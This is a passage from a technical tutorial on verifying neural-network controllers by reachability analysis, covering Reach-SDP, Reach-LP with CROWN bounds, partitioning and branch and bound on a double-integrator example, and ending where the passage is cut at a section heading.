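This gives a smaller program, but an ellipsoid may fit the starting set badly. The smallest ellipse around the starting box is a circle of radius 0.354, which has 57 per cent more area than the box.

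**The network.** The loop contains 17 ReLUs: 15 in the hidden layers and two more that enforce the actuator limits. Let sᵢ be the input of neuron i and yᵢ its output. Adding up the constraints of the previous section gives

vᵀM_mid v = 2 Σ [λᵢ(sᵢyᵢ − yᵢ²) + νᵢ(yᵢ − sᵢ) + ηᵢyᵢ] + 2 Σ λᵢⱼ[(yᵢ − yⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)²] ≥ 0.

The first sum runs over neurons and the second over pairs of neurons, including pairs from different layers. Only the multipliers λᵢ may be negative. Each sᵢ is a known weighted sum of entries of v, so the expression is quadratic in v. There are 51 multipliers for single neurons and 136 for pairs.

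These constraints hold for every state, including states far outside the current set. Hu and colleagues note in the conference version of their paper that upper and lower bounds on each neuron's input would tighten the constraints. The basic method doesn't use these bounds, so it doesn't have the triangle cut.

**The next set.** A half-space a·x⁺ ≤ b becomes

vᵀM_out v = 2(a·x⁺ − b) ≤ 0.

The next state x⁺ lies in an ellipsoid when vᵀM_out v = ‖Cx⁺ + d‖² − 1 ≤ 0. The program has to prove the inequalities on x⁺, so they have the opposite direction to the constraints on the current set and the network, which are assumed.

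### The containment theorem

The theorem behind Reach-SDP concerns a single matrix inequality,

M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. If some permitted choice of multipliers satisfies it, then every state that the loop can reach in one step from the current set lies in the candidate next set.

To prove this, take any state x in the current set. Run the network on it, apply the actuator limits, and stack the results into v. Then:

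1. vᵀM_in v ≥ 0, because x lies in the current set.
2. vᵀM_mid v ≥ 0, because the entries of v come from actual ReLUs.
3. vᵀ(M_in + M_mid + M_out)v ≤ 0, because a symmetric matrix without positive eigenvalues never gives a positive value.

Subtracting the first two terms from the third line gives

vᵀM_out v ≤ −vᵀM_in v − vᵀM_mid v ≤ 0.

For a half-space, the left-hand side is 2(a·x⁺ − b), so a·x⁺ ≤ b. For an ellipsoid, it is ‖Cx⁺ + d‖² − 1, so x⁺ lies in the ellipsoid. Since x was an arbitrary state in the current set, this holds for all of them. A polytope is an intersection of half-spaces, and the argument applies to each of its sides separately, with different multipliers for each side. ∎

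The one-neuron loop of the first section is small enough to check by hand. Its next state is x⁺ = x − y/2, with y = max(0, x) and x between −1 and 1. To prove x⁺ ≤ 0.5, we use v = (x, y, 1) and choose multipliers that give

- vᵀM_in v = ½(1 − x²)
- vᵀM_mid v = y − x
- vᵀM_out v = 2(x − y/2 − 0.5)

The sum is −½(1 − x)². Its matrix has rows (−½, 0, ½), (0, 0, 0) and (½, 0, −½), with eigenvalues −1, 0 and 0, so the theorem applies. The bound is exact, as it was with the linear program. For the double integrator, the same argument needs a 20 × 20 matrix and a solver to find the multipliers.

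The converse of the theorem is false, because the S-procedure is not exact when there are several constraints. The program may therefore return a larger b than necessary.

Rounding can also break the third step of the proof. If the solver's answer leaves a small positive eigenvalue ε, the sum can be as large as ε‖v‖², and the conclusion weakens to a·x⁺ ≤ b + ½ε‖v‖². An engineer can restore the guarantee by bounding ‖v‖ over the current set and increasing b by the resulting bound on ½ε‖v‖².

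### Choosing the smallest next set

Many candidate sets satisfy the theorem, and the best is the smallest. Minimising the area of a polytope directly is hard, so Hu and colleagues fix the facet directions in advance and minimise one offset at a time:

minimise b over b and the multipliers, subject to M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0.

The offset b and all the multipliers enter the matrices linearly, so this is a semidefinite program. The programs for different directions are independent, so a computer can solve them in parallel. Together, the optimal offsets give the smallest polytope with those directions that this relaxation can certify.

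The double integrator example uses eight directions, ±x₁, ±x₂, ±(x₁ − x₂) and ±(x₁ + x₂), which give a polygon with up to eight sides. The first program has 198 unknowns: ten multipliers for the starting box, 187 for the network, and the offset. At later steps the current set has eight sides instead of four, which raises the number of multipliers for the set to 36 and the total number of unknowns to 224.

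The diagonal directions matter because the plant shears the set. To isolate the plant's effect, suppose u were the same for every state in the starting box. One step would then turn the box into a parallelogram with the same area, 0.25, and slanted sides along the direction (1, 1). The smallest axis-aligned box around it has area 0.5. The direction x₁ − x₂ is perpendicular to the slanted sides, so the eight-direction polygon fits the parallelogram exactly.

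After a second step with constant input, the slanted sides are parallel to (2, 1). The matching direction, x₁ − 2x₂, is not among the eight, so the smallest polygon with the chosen directions has area 0.5, twice the true area. This excess would occur even if the relaxation of the network were exact.

According to the paper, well-chosen facets can give very tight bounds, but finding them can be prohibitively hard in higher dimensions. The paper mentions an alternative, a mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It represents the on-off state of each ReLU exactly and returns the exact reachable set if the facet directions match those of the true set, but it scales poorly with the size of the network and with the dimension and volume of the initial set.

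An ellipsoid needs no directions, because the solver chooses its shape and centre. The area of the ellipse ‖Cx⁺ + d‖ ≤ 1 is π/det C, so making det C large makes the ellipse small. The objective is therefore

minimise −log det C,

which is a convex function of a symmetric matrix C with positive eigenvalues. In higher dimensions, the volume is also a constant divided by det C.

The matrix M_out now contains products of the unknowns C and d, so the matrix inequality is no longer linear in them. A standard result about block matrices, the Schur complement, removes this difficulty. Let F be the matrix for which Fv = Cx⁺ + d, and let K be the matrix with a 1 in its bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then M_out = FᵀF − K, and the matrix inequality holds exactly when the larger matrix with block rows

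(M_in + M_mid − K, Fᵀ) and (F, −I)

has no positive eigenvalue, where I is the identity matrix. The entries of F are linear in C and d, so the new condition is convex. This takes one program per step in place of eight. Hu and colleagues recommend ellipsoids for systems with more dimensions and use them for a quadrotor, to which a later section returns.

### Actuator limits as two extra neurons

The original controller never commands an acceleration outside [−1, 1], but a network trained to imitate it may overshoot. Hu and colleagues therefore place a clipping operation between the network and the plant, which replaces any command outside the limits with the nearest permitted value. If z is the raw output of the network, two ReLUs can do the clipping:

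p = max(z + 1, 0) − 1 and u = 1 − max(1 − p, 0).

The first raises any value below −1 to −1, and the second lowers any value above 1 to 1. A raw output of −1.3 gives p = −1 and u = −1, while 1.4 gives p = 1.4 and u = 1. For other limits, the lower limit replaces −1 and the upper limit replaces 1. If the plant has several inputs, each has its own pair of ReLUs. The method covers only limits that apply to each input separately.

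Clipping is nonlinear, so it can't enter the program the way the linear plant does. It needs quadratic constraints, and writing it as two ReLUs allows the existing ReLU constraints to be reused. However, the relaxation then admits input-output pairs that the clipping neurons can't produce, as it does for any other neuron, and this can loosen the bound.

For example, suppose a controller consists only of the two clipping neurons, and its raw command z is known to lie in [−2, 0]. At z = −1, the true input to the plant is −1. The first clipping neuron receives z + 1, which ranges over [−1, 1] and equals 0 at this point. The previous section showed that the relaxation allows a ReLU with this range to output up to ½ when its input is 0. The relaxation therefore allows both p and u to be as high as −0.5.

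The relaxation also admits values of u below −1, outside the very limits that the clipping enforces. In the sphere picture of the previous section, each quantity is the height of a vector. At z = −1, the output vector of the first neuron can be horizontal with length 1, so the output itself has its correct value of 0. The second neuron receives 1 − p, which equals 2 minus the output of the first. Its input vector then has height 2 and length √(2² + 1²) = √5. By the formula (x + r)/2 for the top of the sphere, its output can reach

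(2 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.118,

where the true value is 2. Since u is 1 minus this output, u can fall to −1.118. The pairwise constraint between the two neurons doesn't rule this out.

For a raw command of exactly −1, the relaxation allows inputs u from −1.118 to −0.5. In the double integrator, u adds directly to the velocity, so this range alone would spread the next velocity over an interval of width 0.618, wider than the goal box. In a full network, constraints on other neurons may narrow the interval.

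An engineer can remove part of the error by adding the linear inequality u ≥ −1 to the program, since every true run satisfies it. If a separate sound bound shows that the raw output stays within the limits over the whole current set, the engineer can leave out the clipping neurons for that step because they have no effect.

### Six steps to the goal

The eight offsets the solver returns for R̄(1) become the bᵢ in the constraint on the current set, and eight new programs give R̄(2). Six steps require 48 programs, which Hu and colleagues solved with Mosek, a commercial optimisation package. The network's constraints don't change from step to step, but the solver finds new multipliers each time.

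Four of the facet directions are ±x₁ and ±x₂, so the state limits and the goal can be checked directly from their offsets. The state stays within its limits if the offsets for ±x₁ are at most 5 and those for ±x₂ are at most 1 at every step. It reaches the goal box if all four offsets are at most 0.25 at step six. The bounds meet both conditions, so Reach-SDP proved that every state in the starting box reaches the goal box at step six without breaking the limits.

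The proof covers a starting box of area 0.25, which is 1.25 per cent of the permitted region of positions and velocities, whose area is 20. It also applies to only one trained network of 15 hidden neurons, and a second network trained on the same data would need its own semidefinite programs. The passed check shows that the bounds were tight enough for this goal box, but they might not be tight enough for a smaller one.

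The authors call the bounds tight because their plot shows the computed polygons close to the exact reachable sets. They give no areas or running times for this example. The closeness also depends on the eight directions they picked by hand, and they don't report results for other choices. Such choices are easy to inspect on a plot when the state is two-dimensional, but not when it has many dimensions.

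The conference version of the paper replaces this test with a harder one on the same plant. Hu and colleagues use a network with four hidden layers of ten neurons and start from [3, 4] × [0.5, 1.5], a box four times as large, in which the cart is moving away from the goal. The goal box is also larger, with half-width 0.5, and the velocity limit is 5 instead of 1. Reach-SDP again verified the specification in six steps. The first result is therefore less likely to have depended on a lucky choice of network, but the evidence that the bounds are tight is again a plot.

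Later papers kept the original plant and starting box as a benchmark, often with a different network. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) computes the exact reachable sets and measures how much larger each method's set is at the last step, instead of comparing the sets visually. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) compares interval methods over five steps, using a network with the same layer sizes as the original.

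*Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) chooses the directions automatically by adapting the polytopes. On this plant, with its own network of 10 and 5 hidden neurons, it reports considerably less conservative sets than three methods that solve four optimisation problems per step, especially over longer horizons. Its method solved 74 problems in total and took 10.0 seconds, while the others took 1.1 to 6.0 seconds. The comparison doesn't include Reach-SDP, so we can't tell from it how much the eight hand-picked directions loosen Reach-SDP's bounds. Everett and colleagues did measure Reach-SDP's running time and error on this plant, using a smaller network, when they introduced their linear-programming method.

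## The same double integrator bounded by linear programming with a partitioned initial set

Reach-LP, the linear-programming method of Everett and colleagues, bounds the network's output between two affine functions of the state (linear functions plus a constant). Bounding each facet of the next reachable set then takes one small linear program, or a single formula if the current set is a box. The bounds are looser than those of Reach-SDP, but they are quick enough to compute that an engineer can split the starting box into cells and bound each cell separately.

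### Two affine functions around the network

The affine functions come from CROWN, a method that *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced to certify how far an input can move before a network's answer might change. CROWN needs an interval [l, h] for the input z of each neuron. If a ReLU's interval contains zero, CROWN bounds the output y between two lines:

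θz ≤ y ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l).

The upper line is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. CROWN replaces the triangle's two lower edges, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, with a single line through the origin. The slope θ of this line can be any number from 0 to 1. A ReLU whose input interval doesn't contain zero is linear on that interval and needs no relaxation. CROWN also bounds tanh, sigmoid and arctan between pairs of lines.

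With one line on each side, we can eliminate the neurons by substitution, working backward from the last layer. To bound a weighted sum of neurons from above, we replace each positively weighted neuron with its upper line and each negatively weighted one with its lower line. This gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and we repeat this until only the state is left.

For example, let x lie in [−1, 1], let the first layer compute y₁ = max(0, x + 1) and y₂ = max(0, x), and let a neuron in the second layer receive z = y₁ − y₂. Interval arithmetic puts y₁ between 0 and 2 and y₂ between 0 and 1, so z could be anywhere from −1 to 2, and the second-layer neuron would need a relaxation. Backward substitution uses y₁ = x + 1, which holds over the whole interval, and y₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2. So

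z ≥ x + 1 − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0.

The second-layer neuron is always on and needs no relaxation. Interval arithmetic did not show this because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent, although both depend on the same x. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, compare CROWN with methods that propagate linear bounds forward. Forward methods fix each layer's relaxation without considering later layers, so the bounds loosen as they pass through the network. CROWN propagates bounds backward, which takes the later layers into account and often gives much tighter bounds for moderately more computation.

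For a network π with several outputs, the final result is a pair of matrices Φ and Ψ and a pair of vectors β and α such that

Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α

for every state x in the current set, with one inequality on each side for each output.

### From the network to the next state

Take a facet direction a, written as a row vector, and let Bⱼ be column j of the matrix B. The quantity to bound is

a·x⁺ = a(Ax + c) + Σⱼ (aBⱼ)uⱼ.

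If aBⱼ is positive, a larger control input uⱼ raises a·x⁺, so the upper bound on a·x⁺ uses the upper affine function for that input. If aBⱼ is negative, the upper bound uses the lower affine function. For the cart, B is the column (0.5, 1). In the direction x₂, aB is 1, so the bound uses the upper function. In the direction x₁ − x₂, aB is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it uses the lower one.

Let Υ and Γ collect the selected rows, so that row j comes from Ψ and α when aBⱼ ≥ 0 and from Φ and β otherwise. Then

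a·x⁺ ≤ m·x + n, where m = a(A + BΥ) and n = a(BΓ + c).

The bound for this facet is the maximum of m·x + n over the current set. If that set is a polytope, finding the maximum is a linear program. Its only variables are the states, so the program for the cart has two variables regardless of how many neurons the network has.

If the current set is a box with centre x̊ and half-widths εₖ, no solver is needed. Each coordinate moves to whichever end of its range raises the total, so the maximum is

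m·x̊ + n + Σₖ |mₖ|εₖ.

A similar formula covers other norm balls. For the set of states with ‖(x − x̊)/ε‖ₚ ≤ 1, with entrywise division, the q-norm (1/p + 1/q = 1) of the vector with entries εₖmₖ replaces the sum. A polygon with slanted sides still requires the linear program.

Everett and colleagues timed the solver and the formula on boxes, where both give identical sets. Five steps of the double integrator took 0.229 seconds with the solver and 0.017 seconds with the formula. With 16 cells, the times were 3.308 and 0.265 seconds. On a quadrotor with six states, the formula was about 22 times faster, taking 0.110 seconds against the solver's 2.375. Five steps on boxes require 20 linear programs, two for each coordinate at each step, so the solver added about a hundredth of a second per program. That is slow for a problem with two variables, and most of the time probably goes to setting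 up each problem in the modelling software.

The same inequality handles noise from sensor errors and outside disturbances that stay within known limits. These enter the bound linearly, and each takes whichever limit makes the bound larger. The analyst must also compute the CROWN functions over every measurement the network could receive, instead of every state. Everett and colleagues point out that Reach-SDP doesn't guarantee a bound on the worst-case noise.

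To handle actuator limits, Reach-LP uses the same two clipping neurons as Reach-SDP and sets θ to 0 for both. This keeps its bounds on u within the limits, whereas the semidefinite relaxation allowed u to reach −1.118 when the limit was −1. But when the raw command can cross a limit, the affine bound on that side is a constant equal to the limit, so it no longer reflects how the control depends on the state.

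### Bounding state and control together

In the loop x⁺ = x − max(0, x), negative states stay where they are and positive states go to zero. If the initial set is [−1, 1], the true next set is [−1, 0].

A separate analysis bounds the network first, like the crude method in the first section. The control u = −max(0, x) lies between −1 and 0, and adding this interval to the interval for x gives [−2, 1].

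A joint analysis keeps u as a function of x. CROWN gives −(x + 1)/2 ≤ u ≤ −θx, and adding x to all three parts gives

(x − 1)/2 ≤ x⁺ ≤ (1 − θ)x.

The left side is at least −1 and the right side is at most 1 − θ, so the bound is [−1, 1] for θ = 0 and [−1, 0] for θ = 1. The second bound is exact.

The slope θ = 1 works best for bounding the loop, even though it gives the loosest bound on the network alone. With θ = 0, CROWN gives u ≤ 0, which is the exact upper limit of the network's output. With θ = 1, it gives only u ≤ −x, which allows u to be as large as 1 at x = −1. This larger value does not loosen the bound on the loop, because it occurs only where x is −1.

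One could instead choose θ to make the area between the two lines as small as possible. That area is

½(h − l)(h − θ(h + l)),

so the rule picks θ = 1 when h is larger than −l and θ = 0 when it is smaller. On [−1, 1] the area is 1 for every θ, and the rule gives no guidance. Recent verifiers treat the slopes as variables and adjust them by gradient steps to improve the final bound. A linear program with both lower edges of the triangle would find [−1, 0] without any choice of slope, but it would need a variable for every neuron.

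On the cart, separate analysis can make a safe step fail the check. Suppose CROWN had returned

−0.2x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ −0.2x₁ − 0.8x₂ + 0.1

over the starting box [2.5, 3] × [−0.25, 0.25]. These numbers are invented, but the signs are typical of a controller that brakes harder the faster the cart moves away from the goal. The next velocity is x₂ + u, so it lies between −0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 0.1 and −0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1. By the formula for boxes, its range is [−0.75, −0.35]. The separate analysis finds that u lies in [−0.9, −0.2] and adds the whole velocity range, which gives [−1.15, 0.05]. That interval is three times as wide, and it breaks the velocity limit of −1.

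Any controller that counteracts deviations in the state produces the same effect. The joint inequality subtracts the correction from the deviation, here x₂ − 0.8x₂ = 0.2x₂, while separate analysis adds their sizes, as if the correction could have the wrong sign.

### Splitting the starting set

Splitting [−1, 1] at zero makes the joint bound exact for any slope. On [−1, 0] the neuron is off, so x⁺ = x. On [0, 1] it is on, so x⁺ = 0. The union of these results is [−1, 0].

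The same split is less effective for the separate analysis. On [0, 1], that analysis still combines any x between 0 and 1 with any u between −1 and 0, so the union is [−1, 1]. Cutting [0, 1] into k equal cells leaves an excess of 1/k above zero, which shrinks as k grows but never disappears.

The position of the cuts matters as well as their number. With three equal cells, the middle one is [−⅓, ⅓], where the neuron can still be on or off. With θ = 0, the joint bound for that cell reaches ⅓. Three equal cells therefore give a worse bound than two, because neither of their cuts is at zero.

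Each first-layer neuron switches along a straight line in the position-velocity plane. In an r × r grid of cells, that line can pass through the interior of at most 2r − 1 cells, and the neuron needs no relaxation in the others. In the cells the line crosses, the relaxation still improves because the cells are smaller. If a neuron's input interval has width w and is centred on zero, the relaxation's upper line is w/4 too high at zero, so halving the width halves this error.

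The simplest partitioner divides the initial set into a uniform grid and propagates each cell separately through all the time steps. The union of the results is sound because every starting state lies in some cell. The comparison below splits the starting box into 16 cells and does not split the sets at later steps.

A uniform grid spends as much time on cells whose bounds are already tight as on the rest. The greedy simulation-guided partitioner of Everett and colleagues tries to avoid this:

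1. Sample random starting states, simulate them, and record the smallest box around the samples at each step.
2. Propagate the whole initial set and put it on a list.
3. Take from the list the cell whose reachable set extends farthest beyond the sampled box.
4. If that cell's sets lie inside the sampled boxes at every step, accept it. Otherwise, bisect it, propagate both halves, and put them back on the list.
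5. Repeat the last two steps until the list is empty or the time runs out, and return the union of all cells.

Accepting a cell in this way loses no precision if the result is a box at each step. The true reachable set contains the samples, so any valid box contains the sampled box, and refining a cell inside the sampled box can't shrink the result. The algorithm uses the samples only to choose where to split, so the bounds are guaranteed even if the samples miss an extreme state.

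The list may never become empty. If the true minimum is −1 and the lowest sample is −0.99, then the cell that contains the minimising state always extends beyond the sampled box, however small the cell gets. The user therefore has to limit the time or the number of propagations. A run that ends with k cells has performed 2k − 1 propagations, since each bisection adds one cell and two propagations.

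Both partitioners need much more computation as the number of states grows. A uniform grid with r cells along each of n coordinates has rⁿ cells. With four cells per coordinate, the cart needs 16 cells and a quadrotor with six states needs 4,096. At 0.110 seconds per cell, bounding the quadrotor would take about seven and a half minutes. A system with twelve states would need 16.8 million cells. An engineer can leave some coordinates uncut, and the greedy method may need fewer cells, but neither removes the exponential growth when the bound is loose in every direction.

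### The comparison on a small network

Everett and colleagues compared these methods on the double integrator, controlled by a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons each. They trained the network the same way as the Reach-SDP network and ran each method for five steps. The error is the area-based measure defined in the first section.

| Method | State and control | Cells | Error | Seconds |
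|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN on the network alone | separate | 1 | 654,556 | 0.023 |
| Simulation-guided intervals on the network alone | separate | adaptive | 70,218 | 0.888 |
| Reach-LP | joint | 1 | 1,590 | 0.017 |
| Reach-SDP | joint | 1 | 207 | 42.57 |
| Reach-LP | joint | 16 | 34 | 0.263 |
| Reach-SDP | joint | 16 | 12 | 670.26 |

The method in the top row and unpartitioned Reach-LP both use CROWN to relax the network, but only Reach-LP keeps the link between state and control. Keeping it reduces the error by a factor of about 400 and takes no extra time. The simulation-guided method splits the network's input set to compute finer bounds on its output but, like the method in the top row, discards the link. Its error is 44 times that of Reach-LP, and it takes 50 times as long. Better bounds on the network alone therefore don't offset the error from analyzing the network and the dynamics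 separately, which also compounds from step to step.

The paper's headline result is that Reach-LP gives bounds five times tighter than Reach-SDP in 150 times less computation time. This compares Reach-LP with 16 cells to Reach-SDP with one. Reach-SDP's error is smaller by a factor of 7.7 when both methods use one cell and by a factor of 2.8 when both use 16, so the linear relaxation is looser in both cases. Still, Reach-LP with 16 cells gives a better bound in less than a second than Reach-SDP without a partition gives in 43 seconds.

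Reach-LP could analyse about 2,500 cells, enough for a 50 × 50 grid, in the 42.57 seconds that Reach-SDP takes for one. The table has no results beyond 16 cells, so we don't know whether such a grid would match the error of 12 that partitioned Reach-SDP reached in eleven minutes.

The table's caption also states that Reach-LP is 4,000 times faster than Reach-SDP. The runtimes in the table give a ratio of about 2,500 (42.57 divided by 0.017), and rounding can't explain the difference.

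Even the figure of 2,500 may depend heavily on the implementation. In *ReachLipBnB*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022) ran both methods for five steps on the same plant, with a larger network of 10 and 5 hidden neurons. Reach-SDP took 2.01 seconds, and Reach-LP with the greedy partitioner took 0.89. Their computer was newer, but that seems unlikely to explain why Reach-SDP ran 21 times faster on a larger network. Everett and colleagues wrote their version of Reach-SDP in Python with a general-purpose modelling library, which may account for much of the 42 seconds.

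The errors vary too. An earlier conference version of the work describes the same plant, training procedure and network size. In it, Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, report these figures:

| Method | Cells | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP | 1 | 848 | 0.63 |
| Reach-SDP | 1 | 206 | 20.31 |
| Reach-LP | 16 | 19.87 | 9.87 |
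| Reach-SDP | 16 | 19.35 | 347.14 |

In the conference version, the two methods are almost equally tight with 16 cells, while in the later version Reach-SDP is 2.8 times tighter. The later version's new closed-form solution explains why Reach-LP became faster, but it doesn't change the bounds. A retrained network or a different set of samples could have changed the errors, and neither version repeats the experiment over several trained networks. The conference version's text gives the headline result as a tenfold improvement in tightness in half the time, which matches the figures, but the caption mistakenly gives a tenfold improvement in time and a twofold one in tightness.

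A bound with an error in the hundreds can still be tight enough for a proof. In the conference version, Reach-SDP with one cell had an error of 206 but still proved that the cart ends in a goal box with sides of 0.5, so its final set had an area of at most 0.25. If 206 is the error at the last step, the sampled box had an area of at most 0.0012, about that of a square with sides of 0.035. The controller had brought all the samples close together by then, so even a small absolute excess gave a large ratio. Of the four methods, only unpartitioned Reach-LP, with an error of 848, failed to prove that the cart reaches the goal box.

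The later version makes the goal box twice as wide in position. It lists unpartitioned Reach-LP among the methods that pass but leaves out unpartitioned Reach-SDP, even though its error was about an eighth of Reach-LP's. The wording may be a mistake, so the error figures are a safer basis for comparison than the list.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound keeps splitting cells until the bound is within a user-chosen tolerance of the true optimum, whereas a fixed grid doesn't let the user set the precision in advance. To minimize a function over a box, branch and bound computes lower and upper bounds on the minimum in each cell, discards cells that can't contain the minimum over the box, and splits the most promising of the rest.

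Entesari and colleagues get the bounds in each cell from a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the function J changes by at most L times the distance moved. If a cell has centre x̊ and diagonal d, no point in it is farther than d/2 from the centre, so

J(x̊) − Ld/2 ≤ min J ≤ J(x̊).

They compute L once for each step and direction, using a semidefinite program built from the slope restriction on the activation functions. Each new cell then requires only one evaluation of the network. Once the diagonal of a cell is at most 2ε/L, the two bounds differ by at most ε, so the search eventually reaches any tolerance.

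On the double integrator, reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 raised the number of branches from about 1,100 to 8,800 and the time from 0.99 to 1.52 seconds. A uniform grid over two states would need 10,000 times as many cells to make each one 100 times smaller in each direction. The branch count grows much less than this mainly because the method discards cells early. But the tolerance applies to each step separately, and each step starts from the previous bound, so the excess still accumulates.

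Training the network to have a smaller Lipschitz constant can also help. When Entesari and colleagues did this, the search at the tightest tolerance needed 2,900 branches and 1.23 seconds. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) adds bounds for smooth activation functions that also use the network's curvature and its rate of change. It gives conditions under which these bounds are provably tighter than the simpler ones.

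Splitting the state works best when there are few states and the initial set is large. Entesari and colleagues note that with many inputs, it can be more efficient to split neurons, with one branch where a ReLU is on and one where it is off. The ReLU is linear in each branch, so its relaxation error disappears. However, each further split can double the number of branches, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) identifies the choice of which neuron to split as the deciding factor in whether the method scales.

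Simply fixing a neuron on or off may not improve the bound. In the loop x⁺ = x − max(0, x), the "off" branch has x⁺ = x. If the solver still lets x range over [−1, 1], the bound stays at 1. The branch also implies x ≤ 0, and a multiplier μ ≥ 0 can add this fact to the inequality:

x⁺ ≤ x + μ(−x) = (1 − μ)x.

With μ = 1, the bound is 0, which is exact. β-CROWN, a 2021 extension of CROWN, uses multipliers of this kind and optimises them together with the slopes θ.

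The 2026 algorithm CLIPPER, by Akinwande and colleagues, combines the two kinds of split. It treats several steps of the loop as one network and can split a neuron, an initial state or a state at a later step. It uses the gradient of the bound to estimate which split would help most. On unicycle and attitude-control benchmarks, they compared splitting only the initial set with splitting later states too, creating 96 cells each time. Splitting later states reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 for the unicycle and 1.7 for the attitude controller, but took 25 and 15 per cent longer.

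Other recent work computes such bounds during controller training. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) applies the one-step CROWN bound repeatedly, with a box at each step, so that training can favour controllers that are easier to verify. Shen and Chou compute many reachable sets in parallel on a graphics processor and differentiate them with respect to the network's weights and the planned actions. Training can then penalise large reachable sets, and a planner can recompute the sets while the robot is moving. They tested the method on quadrotors and object-pushing robots, including real hardware, and on systems with up to 72 dimensions.

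## Networks with one hidden layer and more: when the semidefinite bound is exact and how the gap is narrowed

Splitting the initial set reduces the relaxation error in every cell, but each cell needs its own pass through the network. A tighter relaxation gives a better bound from a single pass and may reduce the number of cells needed. In a few simple cases, the semidefinite relaxation is exact.

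### Exact bounds for one neuron and one layer

Azuma and colleagues find DeepSDP exact in three cases. The simplest is a single neuron, y = max(0, x + b), with x in an interval. The bound is exact if x + b is nonnegative at the centre of the interval.

For b = 0, we can see why from the earlier formula for the largest output that the relaxation admits at a given x:

y = ½(x + √((l + u)x − lu)).

If l + u ≥ 0, the right-hand side grows with x, so its maximum is u, reached at x = u. If l + u < 0, the square root shrinks as x grows, and the maximum can move inside the interval. On [−2, 0] the neuron always outputs 0, but the formula reaches ¼ at x = −½. On [−4, 1] the formula reaches 1.042, while the true maximum is 1. The condition l + u ≥ 0 is sufficient for an exact bound but not necessary. Differentiating the formula shows that for positive u an error appears only when l < −3u, so the bound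 is still exact on [−3, 1].

The second case is a network with one hidden layer whose inputs lie in a ball. DeepSDP is not always exact here, since a ball in one dimension is an interval and the neuron on [−2, 0] is a counterexample. The claim by Azuma and colleagues that it is always exact therefore can't be right as stated. Their proof replaces each output vector with its vertical part without showing that the new vectors still satisfy the ReLU constraints, and in this example they don't.

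*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the semidefinite bound is exact in a narrower case, when the ball is centred at zero and each neuron receives one input directly, with no constant added. The example of two neurons on the unit disc, where the semidefinite bound gave √2, is one such case.

In the third case, the inputs lie in a box and each neuron again has one input. The problem separates into single neurons, and the proof relies on each one meeting the condition of the first case. If neurons combine several inputs, the bound can exceed the true maximum. For the two neurons on the square, with inputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the bound was 2.414 and the true maximum was 2. A controller's first layer nearly always combines the states in this way.

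Zhang instead asks how far an input x̂ must move before the network's output comes within a distance ρ of a target ẑ. The relaxation gives a lower bound on the smallest such move. For one neuron with target 1 and x̂ ≤ 0, the bound is loose when ρ lies between 1/(1 + |x̂|) and 1. If x̂ = −1, for example, it is loose when ρ lies between 1/2 and 1.

- For ρ = 0.4, the output must reach 0.6, so the input has to move by 1.6. The relaxation also gives 1.6.
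- For ρ = 0.8, the output must reach 0.2, so the input has to move by 1.2. The relaxation gives 1.039.

In the sphere picture, the input vector in the second case has height −0.28 but length 0.8. Tilting it sideways brings the output vector close enough to the target with a lower objective value than raising it does.

For a whole layer with weight matrix W, let ẑ_min be the smallest entry of the target and let κ = ‖W‖²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞, a number that is at least 1 and grows when the rows of W are nearly dependent. Zhang proves that the relaxation is exact if

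ρ < ẑ_min / (2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx̂ − ẑ‖∞ < ẑ_min² / (2ρκ).

The first inequality ensures that every neuron is clearly active near the target, and the second limits how far away the starting point can be. The relaxation is also exact when the output at x̂ is within ρ of the target, since the distance is then zero. The inverse of WWᵀ exists only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs. The double integrator's networks had two inputs and at least five neurons in the first layer, so the two inequalities don't apply to them.

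### How a second layer opens a gap

Applying a ReLU twice does the same as applying it once, because the first output is never negative. But the relaxation of max(0, max(0, x)) is looser than that of max(0, x). For x̂ = −1, a target of 1 and ρ = 0.4, the relaxation for one layer gave the exact distance of 1.6. Working through Zhang's geometry for two layers gives 1.433.

With one layer, the neuron's output vector has to lie in a ball around the target, and the shortest vector in that ball is vertical. With two layers, only the second output vector has to lie in the ball. The first can be any vector that the second neuron's relaxation can map into the ball, and this larger region contains tilted vectors with a lower objective value. At the relaxed optimum, the first neuron outputs 0.473 and the second outputs 0.644, although the second neuron should leave a positive number unchanged. These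 vectors already satisfy the pairwise constraint between the two neurons, so that constraint doesn't tighten the bound.

Zhang tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits, using 1,000 instances for each setting. For a convolutional network, the relaxation was exact in 100 per cent of cases when he kept only the first layer, and in none when he kept two or more. The networks were not part of a control loop, and the test measured how often the relaxation was exact, not the size of the gap when it wasn't.

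### The limit on relaxing each neuron separately

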